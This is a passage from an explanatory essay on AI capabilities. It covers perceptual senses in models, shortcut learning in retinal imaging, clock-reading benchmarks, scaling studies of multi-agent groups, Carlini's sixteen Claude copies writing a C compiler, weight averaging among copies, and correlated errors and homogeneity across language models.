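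Yudkowsky imagined a "codic cortex" that would do the same for program code. In the Fibonacci sequence, each number is the sum of the two before it. One program can find the tenth number by calling itself to find the ninth and the eighth, and so on down to the start. Another can begin with the first two numbers and keep adding. The programs look different, and a beginner may need several minutes to see that they give the same results. A mind with a codic cortex would perceive them as the same piece of code, just as people perceive the cup as the same colour.

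Bostrom made a similar suggestion in the passage that AI Impacts reprints. He wrote that seeing takes far more computation than geometry but feels easier because the brain has special machinery for vision. A mind with such machinery for engineering or business strategy might find those easy too.

Such a sense would still make mistakes, since no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. Human vision is useful despite its illusions. AlphaEarth's embeddings are a little like what Yudkowsky described, because they are meant to describe the land consistently whichever satellites passed over it. Language models read code as text and have no separate organ for it. They may have learned to recognise some equivalent programs during training, but when translating Bun they still missed cases where similar code behaved differently.

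### Cameras and clocks

A network learns whatever helps it predict, even if that has nothing to do with the subject of the photograph. In Poplin's data, a network could have guessed a patient's ethnicity from traces of the camera in the image. The data came from two sources that used different cameras, and about 90% of the UK Biobank patients were white, compared with 8% of the EyePACS patients used for training.

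Testing each group separately removed most of the benefit of this shortcut, and the network still predicted ethnicity much better than chance. Within EyePACS, however, clinics with different cameras may have served different communities, so the shortcut may still have helped there. It is less likely to explain the result on sex, because everyone in the UK Biobank group was photographed with the same model of camera.

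A model can also use disease as a shortcut to identify sex if the disease is more common in one sex. Delavari and colleagues left out diseased eyes for this reason. In later work on diabetic patients, the same laboratory matched men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of eye disease, according to the Centre for Brain Health's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention*.

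Models often do worse on photographs from a new place. The accuracy of Korot's network fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on photographs from another eye centre. It was 85.4% on healthy eyes there but 69.4% on eyes with disease in the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision, so differences in the patients probably contributed more to the drop than differences in the equipment. HealthDay's *AI Model of Retinal Age Can Predict Clinical Aging* (2026) describes a model that estimates age with an average error of 2.78 years on patients like those in its training data. The error was 3.39 years in one outside group and 8.63 years in another.

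General models that accept both images and text struggle to read clocks. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reported on ClockBench, a test with 180 specially drawn clocks and 720 questions. When the test came out in September 2025, the best of 11 models got 13.3% right and people got 89.1%. By April 2026, the best model scored 50.1% and people 90.1%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

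Thinking for longer doesn't seem to help. On a ClockBench leaderboard from between those dates, Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in the version that reasons before answering. GPT-5 showed a similar gap. If a model misjudges where the hands point, it can only reason from the wrong position.

The errors suggest that models partly default to familiar answers. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever the clock shows, probably because watches in advertisements are set to that time. On other dials, they tend to answer in multiples of ten. GPT-5 gave detailed reasoning for reading an ammeter as 26 amps when it showed 20, while the smaller GPT-5-Mini expressed clear uncertainty and correctly guessed 20.

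In *State Beyond Appearance*, Hu and colleagues (2026) see the problem much as Yudkowsky might have. They ask whether a model represents the position of a clock's hands the same way when the clock's style changes. By this account, the models lack a sense for dials. Extra training on clocks improves their reading, so the weakness may not be permanent.

The 50.1% figure also predates GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) used both models, along with a specialised clock reader, to check whether computer-generated clocks showed the intended time, which suggests that newer models have become useful for reading clocks.

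### People have instruments too

People also have cameras, satellites and sleep laboratories, and they built every instrument described here. A doctor can look at an infrared scan on a screen as easily as a computer can process it, so the machine largely loses its advantage in detecting signals outside the human senses, at least where a display can show them clearly.

It does less to remove AI's advantage in using what the instruments record. A person has to read the data through a screen or a summary, and can act on only about ten bits a second. *A foundation model for sleep-based risk stratification and clinical outcomes* points out that doctors often reduce a whole night in the sleep laboratory to one number, the average count of pauses in breathing and shallow breaths per hour. AlphaEarth also outperformed summaries of satellite data that experts had designed by hand.

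People can also use the models as instruments. A doctor who reads SleepFM's forecast gets some of the benefit of the patterns it detects without being able to see them, but has to decide when to trust the forecast. The lesson that taught people to tell men's eyes from women's shows that people can sometimes learn to see such patterns themselves, but only the part that someone has put into words.

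### Waiting for the measurement

Faster computers can't speed up the events that sensors record. UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010. To learn who would have a heart or circulatory event within five years of an eye photograph, researchers had to wait five years, and they ended up with only 631 events.

Measuring more people at once helps only partly. Ten times as many volunteers would have about as many events in the first six months as the original group had in five years. But those events would show who was at risk within six months. The warning signs of an event in the fifth year may be different, and researchers would still have to wait five years to find out.

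An AI that learns quickly can avoid waiting for measurements if somebody has already made them. SleepFM's recordings would take 67 years to play back to back, but laboratories had made many of them at the same time, some as long ago as 1999, so the data were ready when Thapa and colleagues needed them. Many archives probably contain patterns that nobody has looked for. AI could find these as fast as it can process the files, but it would then have to wait for new measurements, as people do.

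Thapa and colleagues suggest that models like SleepFM could eventually work with wearable devices. A million wristbands would record a million nights of sleep every night, but researchers would still have to wait six years to learn which wearers develop dementia in that time.

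## Groups of agents: controlled tests of when more of them help

Like people, AI agents can work in groups, but in a controlled test this greatly helped or harmed their performance depending on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small groups on the same tasks, with the same total budget. On financial analysis, the best kind of group scored 81% higher than a single agent. On a planning task from the game Minecraft, every kind of group scored 39% to 70% lower.

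The equal budget separates the effect of working together from the effect of doing more work. The 64 copies that translated Bun finished far sooner than one copy could have, but they also wrote more tokens per hour, so that project can't show whether a group makes better use of each token.

### Five ways to organise the work

Kim and colleagues compared five arrangements. A single agent does the whole task itself. Independent agents work without seeing each other's results, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised group, a coordinator divides the task among the other agents and checks what comes back. In a decentralised group, agents of equal standing discuss the task over several rounds. A hybrid group has a coordinator, but the other agents can also talk to each other.

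The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All arrangements had the same tools and instructions. Trials averaged 4,800 tokens of reasoning regardless of how many agents shared them, so each agent in a group could take fewer steps than an agent working alone. The table gives average scores for three of the arrangements.

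| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 55% | 63.1% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 21% | 31.9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 56% | 62.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Discussion among equals did slightly better than a single agent at finding information (34.7%) and at office tasks (66.4%). The average change across all the tasks and all four kinds of group was −0.3%, effectively none. The results in the last two rows are less certain because each model attempted only 20 problems per arrangement.

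### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

A financial question often splits into parts that agents can answer in any order. In one example, one agent looked at news and regulation, another at company filings and a third at the effect on operations, and a coordinator combined their findings. A single agent had to research these parts one after another and covered less ground.

The Minecraft tasks have steps that depend on each other. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite into place and crafted the wall, in three steps. A centralised group assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But looking up the recipe takes only a moment and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did useful work.

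Messages between agents also used up the budget. A single agent needed 7.2 turns per task on average, a centralised group 27.7 and a hybrid group 44.3. An even split of the 4,800 tokens would give the single agent about 670 per turn, the centralised group 170 and the hybrid group 110 (roughly 80 words).

A budget of 4,800 tokens is tiny by current standards. GPT-5.6 Sol in its fast mode could write that many in about six seconds. With a larger budget, a group could hold its discussions and still have enough tokens left for the task, so the small budget may explain some of the loss on planning. Dividing three steps that must be done in order among several agents would still be wasteful.

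Kim and colleagues also conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45%, which they call their most robust finding. This is plausible, since a task that one agent nearly always completes leaves little to gain, and the rule held for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and task in the last two rows of the table. However, the term that measures whether extra agents help less on tasks where single agents do well did not pass their strictest statistical test. The result that did pass was that scores in general are higher on such tasks. The Minecraft result can't settle whether the rule is right, because single agents scored above 45% there and the steps also depend on each other.

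### How errors spread

A mistake can do more damage in a group if other agents build on it. Kim and colleagues used the agents' transcripts to estimate how much extra work such failures caused, with a single agent counted as 1. The estimates were 4.4 for centralised groups, 5.1 for hybrid groups, 7.8 for groups that discussed as equals and 17.2 for independent agents.

Averaged over the six tasks in the table, independent agents failed about 62% of the time and single agents 54.5%. Independent agents therefore failed 1.14 times as often, so the factor of 17 doesn't mean that they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. These factors also did little to predict which systems would succeed once the researchers had accounted for other measurements.

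The rates of particular errors are easier to interpret.

| Error | Single agent | Independent agents | Equals in discussion | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated errors in calculation | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out something already established | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings between agents | none | none | 3.2% | 1.8% |

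Mutual checking evidently reduces errors. It works best against omissions, perhaps because a coordinator sees every agent's results. Independent agents, whose work went unchecked, made about as many errors as an agent working alone. Too much communication also caused errors. In hybrid groups, misunderstandings rose to 12.4% and calculation errors to 26.4%. Checking took tokens away from the task, so the groups that checked their work did not score higher on average.

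### Eight agents for nine hours, or one for seventy-two

Groups with much larger budgets can do better. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested one to eight agents working for up to 72 hours on 30 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate prediction program. The score is the agents' percentile rank among the contestants, from 0 for last place to 100 for first.

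The agents, which the paper calls subagents, share a database of every program they have written and its score, but they don't talk to each other. Whenever an agent is free, the system picks a program, favouring the best ones, and the agent tries to improve it. Sometimes the system gives the agent two programs to combine. Each agent has its own GPU, and a separate process scores the programs on data whose answers the agents can't see.

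Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that a simple formula describes the average score *P* of *N* agents after *t* hours:

*P* = 100 × *g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = α × log(γ*t* + 1) × log(β*N* + 1)

For agents based on Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, the best fit was α = 0.973, β = 4.854 and γ = 2.631. Logarithms to base 10 reproduce the measured scores. For one agent working for 72 hours,

*g* = 0.973 × log(190.4) × log(5.854) = 1.70

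which gives a score of 63.0. Eight agents working for nine hours use the same amount of GPU time. For them,

*g* = 0.973 × log(24.7) × log(39.8) = 2.17

and the score is 68.4. By the same formula, the eight agents would reach 63.0 after only 4.3 hours, about 17 times sooner than the single agent. Sharing out a fixed amount of work among eight agents could never make it more than eight times faster. The eight must therefore be doing different work. They try many approaches from the start, whereas a single agent can spend days refining a mediocre one.

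The formula also gives the best way to split a budget. With 72 hours of GPU time, six agents working for 12 hours would score 68.5, about the same as eight agents working for nine hours. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget, so a budget four times as large is best split among twice as many agents, each working twice as long.

This formula predicts that more agents always help, because it has no term for the overhead of coordinating them. After 72 hours, it predicts scores of 74.4 for four agents and 78.0 for eight, but the measured scores were 76.5 and 76.0. Each measured score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so using eight agents may have a small benefit that the experiment didn't detect.

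The shared database mattered more. Eight agents that started every attempt from scratch, without the database, scored 65.2 after 72 hours. A single agent that could build on its own earlier programs scored 63.5. The eight agents finished earlier but scored only 1.7 points higher.

Using a better model also helped about as much as running the agents eight times as long. Eight agents using the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.7 after three hours, while eight using Gemini 3.0 Pro took 24 hours to reach 71.8. After 72 hours, the agents using 3.1 Pro ranked above about 83% of the contestants. The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, because many winning programs are public and the models may have been trained on them.

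### Ten teams of ten

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to use up to 100 agents. Its 12 tasks range from speeding up GPU programs to writing formal proofs, and each has an automatic scorer. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, and worked for 12 hours. Teams had no manager or assigned roles, but members could read and post notes on a shared forum. A team's score was the best result any member achieved.

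Giving one agent more time helped little on a task that involves classifying the nodes of a network. Doubling the time from six hours to 12 raised the average score from 52.0 to 52.7, while using two agents for six hours each, the same total time, raised it by 5.4 points. Wang and colleagues varied the time only on this task, so longer sessions may help more on other tasks.

The researchers explain the value of repeated attempts with a statistical model. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* independent attempts scores on average

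μ + *a*<sub>*N*</sub> σ

where *a*<sub>10</sub> is 1.54 and *a*<sub>100</sub> is 2.51. Going from 10 attempts to 100 therefore costs ten times as much but adds less than one standard deviation. On the network task, single agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8, or 81.7. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5. The best of ten such teams should score 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or 92.1, which is 13% higher with the same number of agents. The measured lead was 17%.

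The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its average lead across all 12 was 27%. But each task had only ten or eleven team runs, so the best-of-ten result depends heavily on one or two lucky teams.

A single team of 100 has only one attempt, so its expected score is the mean for teams of that size, and the mean doesn't keep rising as teams grow. On all four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried very large teams, the score fell between 64 agents and 100. Ten teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30%. One likely reason is that agents copy each other. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes, which spreads a discovery quickly but leaves fewer agents looking for a different one. Part of the fall may also be because the forum's index showed the largest teams only new and unread posts.

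Extra attempts alone don't explain how well these teams did. On the network task, a team of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten separate agents averaged 69.1. Both groups used the same model for the same time, so the extra ten points or so must come from what the teammates told each other. The team finds solutions that its members would rarely find alone, even though no individual agent thinks better than before.

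Adding a manager to assign the work made the teams worse. On a groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams without a manager averaged 76.5. Workers had to wait for the manager and learned of each other's discoveries only through it. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result on financial analysis, where a coordinator helped most. The difference may be that a financial question can be divided into parts and assigned to different workers. In Wang's tasks, everyone was improving the same solution, and the most useful information was which changes had just worked.

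A group of weaker agents can sometimes replace a stronger one. A team of ten Qwen agents costs about as much as one or two agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. When Qwen teams and Sol agents were compared at the price of five Sol agents, the Qwen teams did better on four of eight tasks. Using a team of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents added little on tasks the model already did well on, which fits Kim's suggestion that a high starting score leaves less to gain.

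### Choosing among attempts

Extra attempts help less when there is no way to score them. In *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026) ran an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, eight times on each question in a set that required long web searches. A single run was right 27% of the time, while at least one of the eight was right 59% of the time.

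If every run had an independent 27% chance of success on every question, that second figure would be 92%. It is only 59% because on some questions nearly every run fails. Reaching even 59% requires being able to tell which run is right. Taking the most common answer gave only 33%, probably because the right answer often appeared in only one or two runs. Choosing the run that reported the highest confidence gave 51%.

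Lee and colleagues did better, reaching 56%, by having another agent investigate the eight runs. Together the runs are far too long for its context window, so it first compares the final answers, then searches the records of particular runs for the evidence behind them. This added 5.7% to the cost. Summarising every run first added 41% and gave slightly worse results.

The same experiment illustrates both the benefit and the drawback of giving each agent its own context window. Eight agents can read eight times as much as one, and the dead ends each one explores don't take up space in the others' windows. But whoever combines their work sees only the parts that are passed on, which may leave out an important detail.

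### Putting the pieces back together

Dividing a job creates a different problem, because changes that are useful separately may clash. Li, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Parallel AI Agent Collaboration as Graph-Structured Distributed Block Optimization*, give the example of a shop's program that should apply a discount once but doesn't apply it at all. One agent adds the discount to the pricing code, another adds it to the checkout code, and a third repairs the receipt. They measure what is wrong with the program by

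*F* = 2(1 − *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *x*<sub>3</sub>)

where each *x* is 1 if the program includes that agent's change and 0 if it doesn't. Without any changes, *F* is 3. The three changes on their own reduce it by 2, 2 and 1. All three together apply the discount twice and leave *F* at 2, an improvement of only 1. The pricing and receipt changes alone bring it to zero.

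A coordinator can avoid such clashes by sorting the changes into sets whose members don't affect each other, then using the set with the largest total gain. If it needs *k* sets, it keeps at least 1/*k* of the gains the agents achieved separately. In the example, two sets are enough, which guarantees at least 2.5 of the total gain of 5, and the coordinator keeps 3. If 20 agents change parts that all depend on one another, the guarantee falls to a twentieth. Repeating the process can recover more, but each round takes time.

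Even changes that don't clash can take longer to produce in parallel. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SquidAgent*, identify two costs that an agent working alone avoids. Each worker has to rediscover things the coordinator already knows, and someone has to reconcile differences in the results, such as two names for the same thing. Dividing the work saves time only if

sum of all parts > longest part + rediscovery + reconciliation

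Suppose a report has four chapters of 3,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 2,000 tokens. One agent has to write all 10,000 tokens in sequence. Four agents working in parallel need only the time for the longest chapter, 3,000 tokens, plus perhaps 2,500 for rediscovery and 2,000 for reconciliation, so they finish in three quarters of the time. If rediscovery and reconciliation take twice as many tokens, the four agents take 20% longer than one.

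Lin and colleagues reduce both kinds of overhead with a method no human team could use. Each worker starts with a copy of the coordinator's context, so it already has every decision the coordinator has made. The coordinator also writes down shared conventions before the work begins. The system estimates the overhead in advance and leaves the work undivided when the expected saving is small. On nine tasks, it was on average 2.6 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Code.

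### A discussion inside one model

A single model may get some of the benefits of a group. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) studies models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. It proposes that their reasoning resembles a conversation between several points of view, and that this partly explains why they outperform models without such training.

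To test this, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward models only for correct answers. Conversational behaviour still increased. This suggests the behaviour is useful, since training tends to strengthen whatever leads to reward, but the increase could also be a side effect of something else that helps, such as reasoning for longer.

In another test, researchers first trained some models on examples of reasoning written as conversations and others on examples written as monologues. The models trained on conversations then improved considerably faster than those trained on monologues or given no such preparation. This is better evidence that conversation causes the improvement, because the researchers chose which style each model learned. But the test measured how fast models learn to reason, and a model that already reasons well might not need the conversation.

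An internal discussion avoids most of the drawbacks of a group. All the voices share one context window, so the model doesn't have to rediscover information or pass it on in summaries. But the voices take turns, so the discussion saves no time, and they all use up the same window. If models become better at checking themselves in this way, groups will be less useful for criticism, but they will still be able to read more and try more approaches at the same time.

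## Groups of copies: sixteen runs of one model write a compiler

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that sixteen copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler for the programming language C in two weeks, without a manager. The compiler could build the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

His account, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, puts the cost at just under $20,000. In nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. They produced 100,000 lines of Rust, at about 20 cents and 1,400 written tokens per line. The Bun translation used half as many tokens per line, but it started from a finished program.

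The compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried. It built Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, as well as the database SQLite, the video program FFmpeg and a working version of the game Doom. The copies had no internet access, so they couldn't download another compiler's code. Their training data probably included some, though, since the code of GCC, a widely used C compiler, is public.

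Each copy wrote about seven tokens a second on average, a tenth of Opus 4.6's standard speed, so it must have spent most of its time reading, building and testing. At that pace, one copy would have needed 32 weeks to write as much as all sixteen did. The group wasn't necessarily sixteen times faster than one copy, because it did some work more than once, and Carlini didn't run one copy alone for comparison.

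### Claiming and merging work

Each copy worked on its own version of the code. To claim a task, it put a text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, Git, the program that tracked the changes, made the second one choose another. When a copy finished, it merged the others' changes into its own version, sent the result to the shared version and deleted the text file. Changes often clashed, but the copies could usually resolve the conflicts. Having separate versions also kept the copies from discarding each other's unsaved work, as copies sharing one folder had done in the first Bun run.

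After each task, a new session began with an empty context window. If the copies worked without breaks, a session lasted a little under three hours. At the start of each new session, the copy had to learn the state of the project from notes, which often listed approaches that had failed. This catching up is probably one reason the copies read 14 tokens for every token they wrote.

The title of InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) is fair, because Carlini wrote none of the compiler but put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback that guided the copies. For example, the copies couldn't track time and would spend hours running tests, so he added a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of them. Each copy had its own sample, which stayed the same from run to run so that the copy could check whether it had broken anything. Together,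 the copies' samples covered all the tests.

He also gave some copies special jobs. One removed duplicate code, because language models often write functions that a program already has. Another criticised the design the way an experienced Rust programmer might.

### Sixteen copies, one fault

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each copy could work on a different one. Once nearly all of them passed, each copy took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. The Linux kernel was harder to divide because compiling it is one large job. Every copy ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen copies were no more useful than one.

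Carlini solved this by changing the test. GCC could already compile the kernel correctly, so the new test used GCC for most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler for the rest. If the resulting kernel worked, the new compiler had compiled its share of the files correctly. If the kernel failed, the copy could compile some of those files with GCC instead and try again. Halving the number of suspect files each time would find one bad file among a thousand in about ten tries.

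Each copy now had different files and found different faults, so all sixteen could work at once. A few faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled two particular files together, and finding those pairs required another search.

The copies had the skill to fix the faults, but they all encountered the same one first. A human team could also get stuck on one fault, though its members would probably have talked and left it to one person. The problem arose partly because Carlini had given his copies no way to talk except through files. His solution also relied on comparison with a finished compiler, and a wholly new kind of program would have no finished equivalent.

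### What the compiler could not do

A PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode, and Linux limits the code that runs in that mode to 32 kilobytes. The new compiler's version took up more than 60 kilobytes, so it passed this part to GCC. The new compiler's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a program a computer can run, were unfinished and had bugs. The compiler also failed on some projects, and the programs it produced were less efficient than those GCC produced with all of GCC's optimisations switched off.

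Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limits, but new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that already worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. If so, sixteen more copies would have added little. A better model did help. The previous version, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Opus 4.6 is now several versions old.

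Chris Lattner, who created the C compiler Clang, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026). He argued that AI automates the writing of code, which makes the design and long-term care of software more important.

### What copies can share

Adding a seventeenth copy of Claude takes only more computing power, whereas a human team would have to find or train another compiler expert. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, Bostrom contrasts copying with human reproduction, in which each new mind starts out helpless and without its parents' knowledge. He also expected a "copy clan" with a common goal to avoid the conflicts of purpose that make large human groups inefficient.

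Copies can also exchange exact records of their work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) notes that AI researchers could share code and experiment logs without years of education. But a record isn't always enough to learn from. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching another agent's decisions may not reveal what caused the outcome. A log might show that a copy rewrote a function and that the tests then passed, but not whether they would have passed without the change.

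During training, copies can also share what they learn by combining changes to their weights. Each copy starts with the same weights *w*, reads different text and works out its own change Δ. All the copies then adopt the average:

*w*<sub>new</sub> = *w* + (Δ<sub>1</sub> + Δ<sub>2</sub> + … + Δ<sub>*n*</sub>) / *n*

If each copy reads the same amount of text and the copies average their weights after every step, the simplest training method gives exactly the same result as one copy reading all the text in a single step. If they train separately for longer before averaging, their weights drift apart and the average may not work well for any of them.

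Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, considers this a major advantage over brains. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) argues that it explains how chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. If knowledge depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware, as he thinks it does in a brain, it can't be copied directly into another. The learner has to imitate the teacher's outputs, which he calls "a slow and painful process".

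### A sentence and a trillion bits

A summary of one of his lectures, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, puts the information in a spoken sentence at about 100 bits. This agrees with the estimate of one bit per character, since a 20-word sentence has roughly 100 characters. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies with a trillion connections exchange roughly a trillion bits when they average their weights. A person would need more than 3,000 years to pass on that much at ten bits a second.

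The comparison overstates the advantage, because the copies send a trillion bits but learn far less. Suppose 10,000 copies each read a different 500-word page. At five characters a word and one bit a character, the pages contain 25 million bits, and the weight changes can't carry more new information than that. This is 1/40,000 of a trillion bits, but the pages still contain 250,000 sentences, which would take a person about 350 hours to read.

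Averaging also dilutes rare lessons. If only one of the 10,000 copies has seen a fact, that copy's change makes up one ten-thousandth of the average. Developers can repeat the fact or train in larger steps, but one copy seeing a fact once won't reliably teach it to the whole group.

Bostrom imagined sharing on a much larger scale, with a billion copies pooling their memories so that each would know everything any of them had learned in the previous hour. If each copy retained two bits a second, Landauer's estimate for people, together they would learn 7.2 trillion bits an hour. A model with a trillion weights could hold about half of that, at 3.6 bits per weight, so the copies would fill their weights in half an hour unless most of what they learned was the same. They could keep the rest in a shared database, which is closer to what Bostrom described, but each copy would have to find the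 right entry when it needed it.

He also noted that direct transfer needs a common format. Two models with different designs can't average their weights, so Claude and GPT would have to teach each other through text or other outputs, as people do.

### What released copies share today

Copies of a released model start with the same skills and can exchange files, logs and whole contexts. They normally don't exchange weight changes, because their weights stay fixed after release, so Bostrom's hourly pooling doesn't exist in ordinary products. Carlini's copies learned from each other only through the code and notes they left behind.

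A physicist makes this objection to Hinton in OhmyNews' *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"). The article quotes Hinton comparing the copies to 10,000 people who all automatically know whatever one of them has learned. The physicist replies that a chatbot only seems to learn from its users, because the system retrieves stored conversations.

The objection is right about current products, but Hinton's 2023 argument was about how models acquire their knowledge, which does involve averaging. The article also discusses the case where one copy's data would raise a weight and another's would lower it. Training already handles this by averaging, though the compromise may serve both cases less well.

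### Models that make the same mistakes

A group gains less from its size when its members think alike, and even models from different companies think surprisingly alike. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They left out the other questions because any two good models will agree on most of the right answers. They used existing answers from two public leaderboards.

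| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. People who share a misconception would also agree more often than chance, and the study has no human comparison. The differences between pairs of models are more informative. Pairs from the same company agreed more, as did pairs with the same underlying design.

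More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers. By the researchers' formula for Helm, when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same answer about 60% of the time. The figure is 74% if both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Part of this increase could come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

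The study didn't test copies of one model, but it included two models that were close to being copies: a text-only Llama and a version Meta built on top of it that can process images. The two gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Real copies can still answer a little differently, because models usually choose each token partly at random. That is why eight runs of one model could find answers that a single run missed.

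A third test shows how much shared errors reduce the value of a second opinion. Twenty models rated how well 60 people's CVs fitted 30 jobs, and the researchers rated some of the same pairs by hand. If *n* raters' errors each have variance σ² and every two raters' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

When errors are independent, the correlation between them (ρ) is zero, and averaging 20 ratings cuts the typical error by 78%. For models of average accuracy from different companies, ρ was about 0.65. Averaging ratings from 20 of them would cut the error by only 18%, and adding more models could never cut it by more than 19%. The true correlation may be lower, because any error in a human rating made all the models appear to share an error.

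This affects groups in which copies check each other's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark another's answers, the marking model accepted wrong answers that it would also have given, so weaker models looked better than they were. The reviewing copies in the Bun project did find real bugs, but they had the same false beliefs in their weights as the translator. An outside check, such as a test or a comparison with GCC, is more likely to catch a mistake caused by one of those beliefs.

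### Time is a river

Similar thinking also limits how many ideas a group can come up with. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended questions from real conversations with a chatbot. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of these questions 50 times each, and they describe 25 of the models in detail.

The researchers measured how similar two answers were by the cosine between their embeddings, which can be at most 1. When a single model answered the same question repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a question came from about eight different models on average. Two models from the same developer wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

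Jiang and colleagues used random pairs of answers to different questions as a baseline, and these had similarities of 0.1 to 0.2. A similarity of 0.8 looks extreme against that baseline partly because two answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary, even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at answers to the same question that expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, compared with 61.2% of all pairs in one of Jiang's tests. Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but a smaller effect remains.

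Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. At that rate, only about three of sixteen answers would compare time to something else. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so the models may just reflect what people write. Nobody has measured how often people would choose it under the same conditions. The researchers tried a small pilot study with people but suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

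Changing the instructions can make the answers slightly more varied. With the most effective wordings, such as telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise, so the models mostly spread their answers more evenly over the same ideas.

### A hundred Einsteins

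Trammell applies the same concern to research. He writes that even if every copy of Claude Fable 5 were as clever as Einstein, the copies would share biases, and a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Einstein disliked the role of chance in the theory and argued about it with Bohr for years, but a hundred copies of him might have agreed to look for a different theory.

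He calls the lack of diversity a severe limitation today but doesn't expect it to last. Artificial networks are much easier to change than brains, so further training could eventually make a group of models more diverse than a human team of the same size. This is plausible but untested. It's easy to train models on different material but harder to make them disagree in useful ways. The leaderboard results also suggest that models become more alike as they become more accurate, at least as companies train them now.

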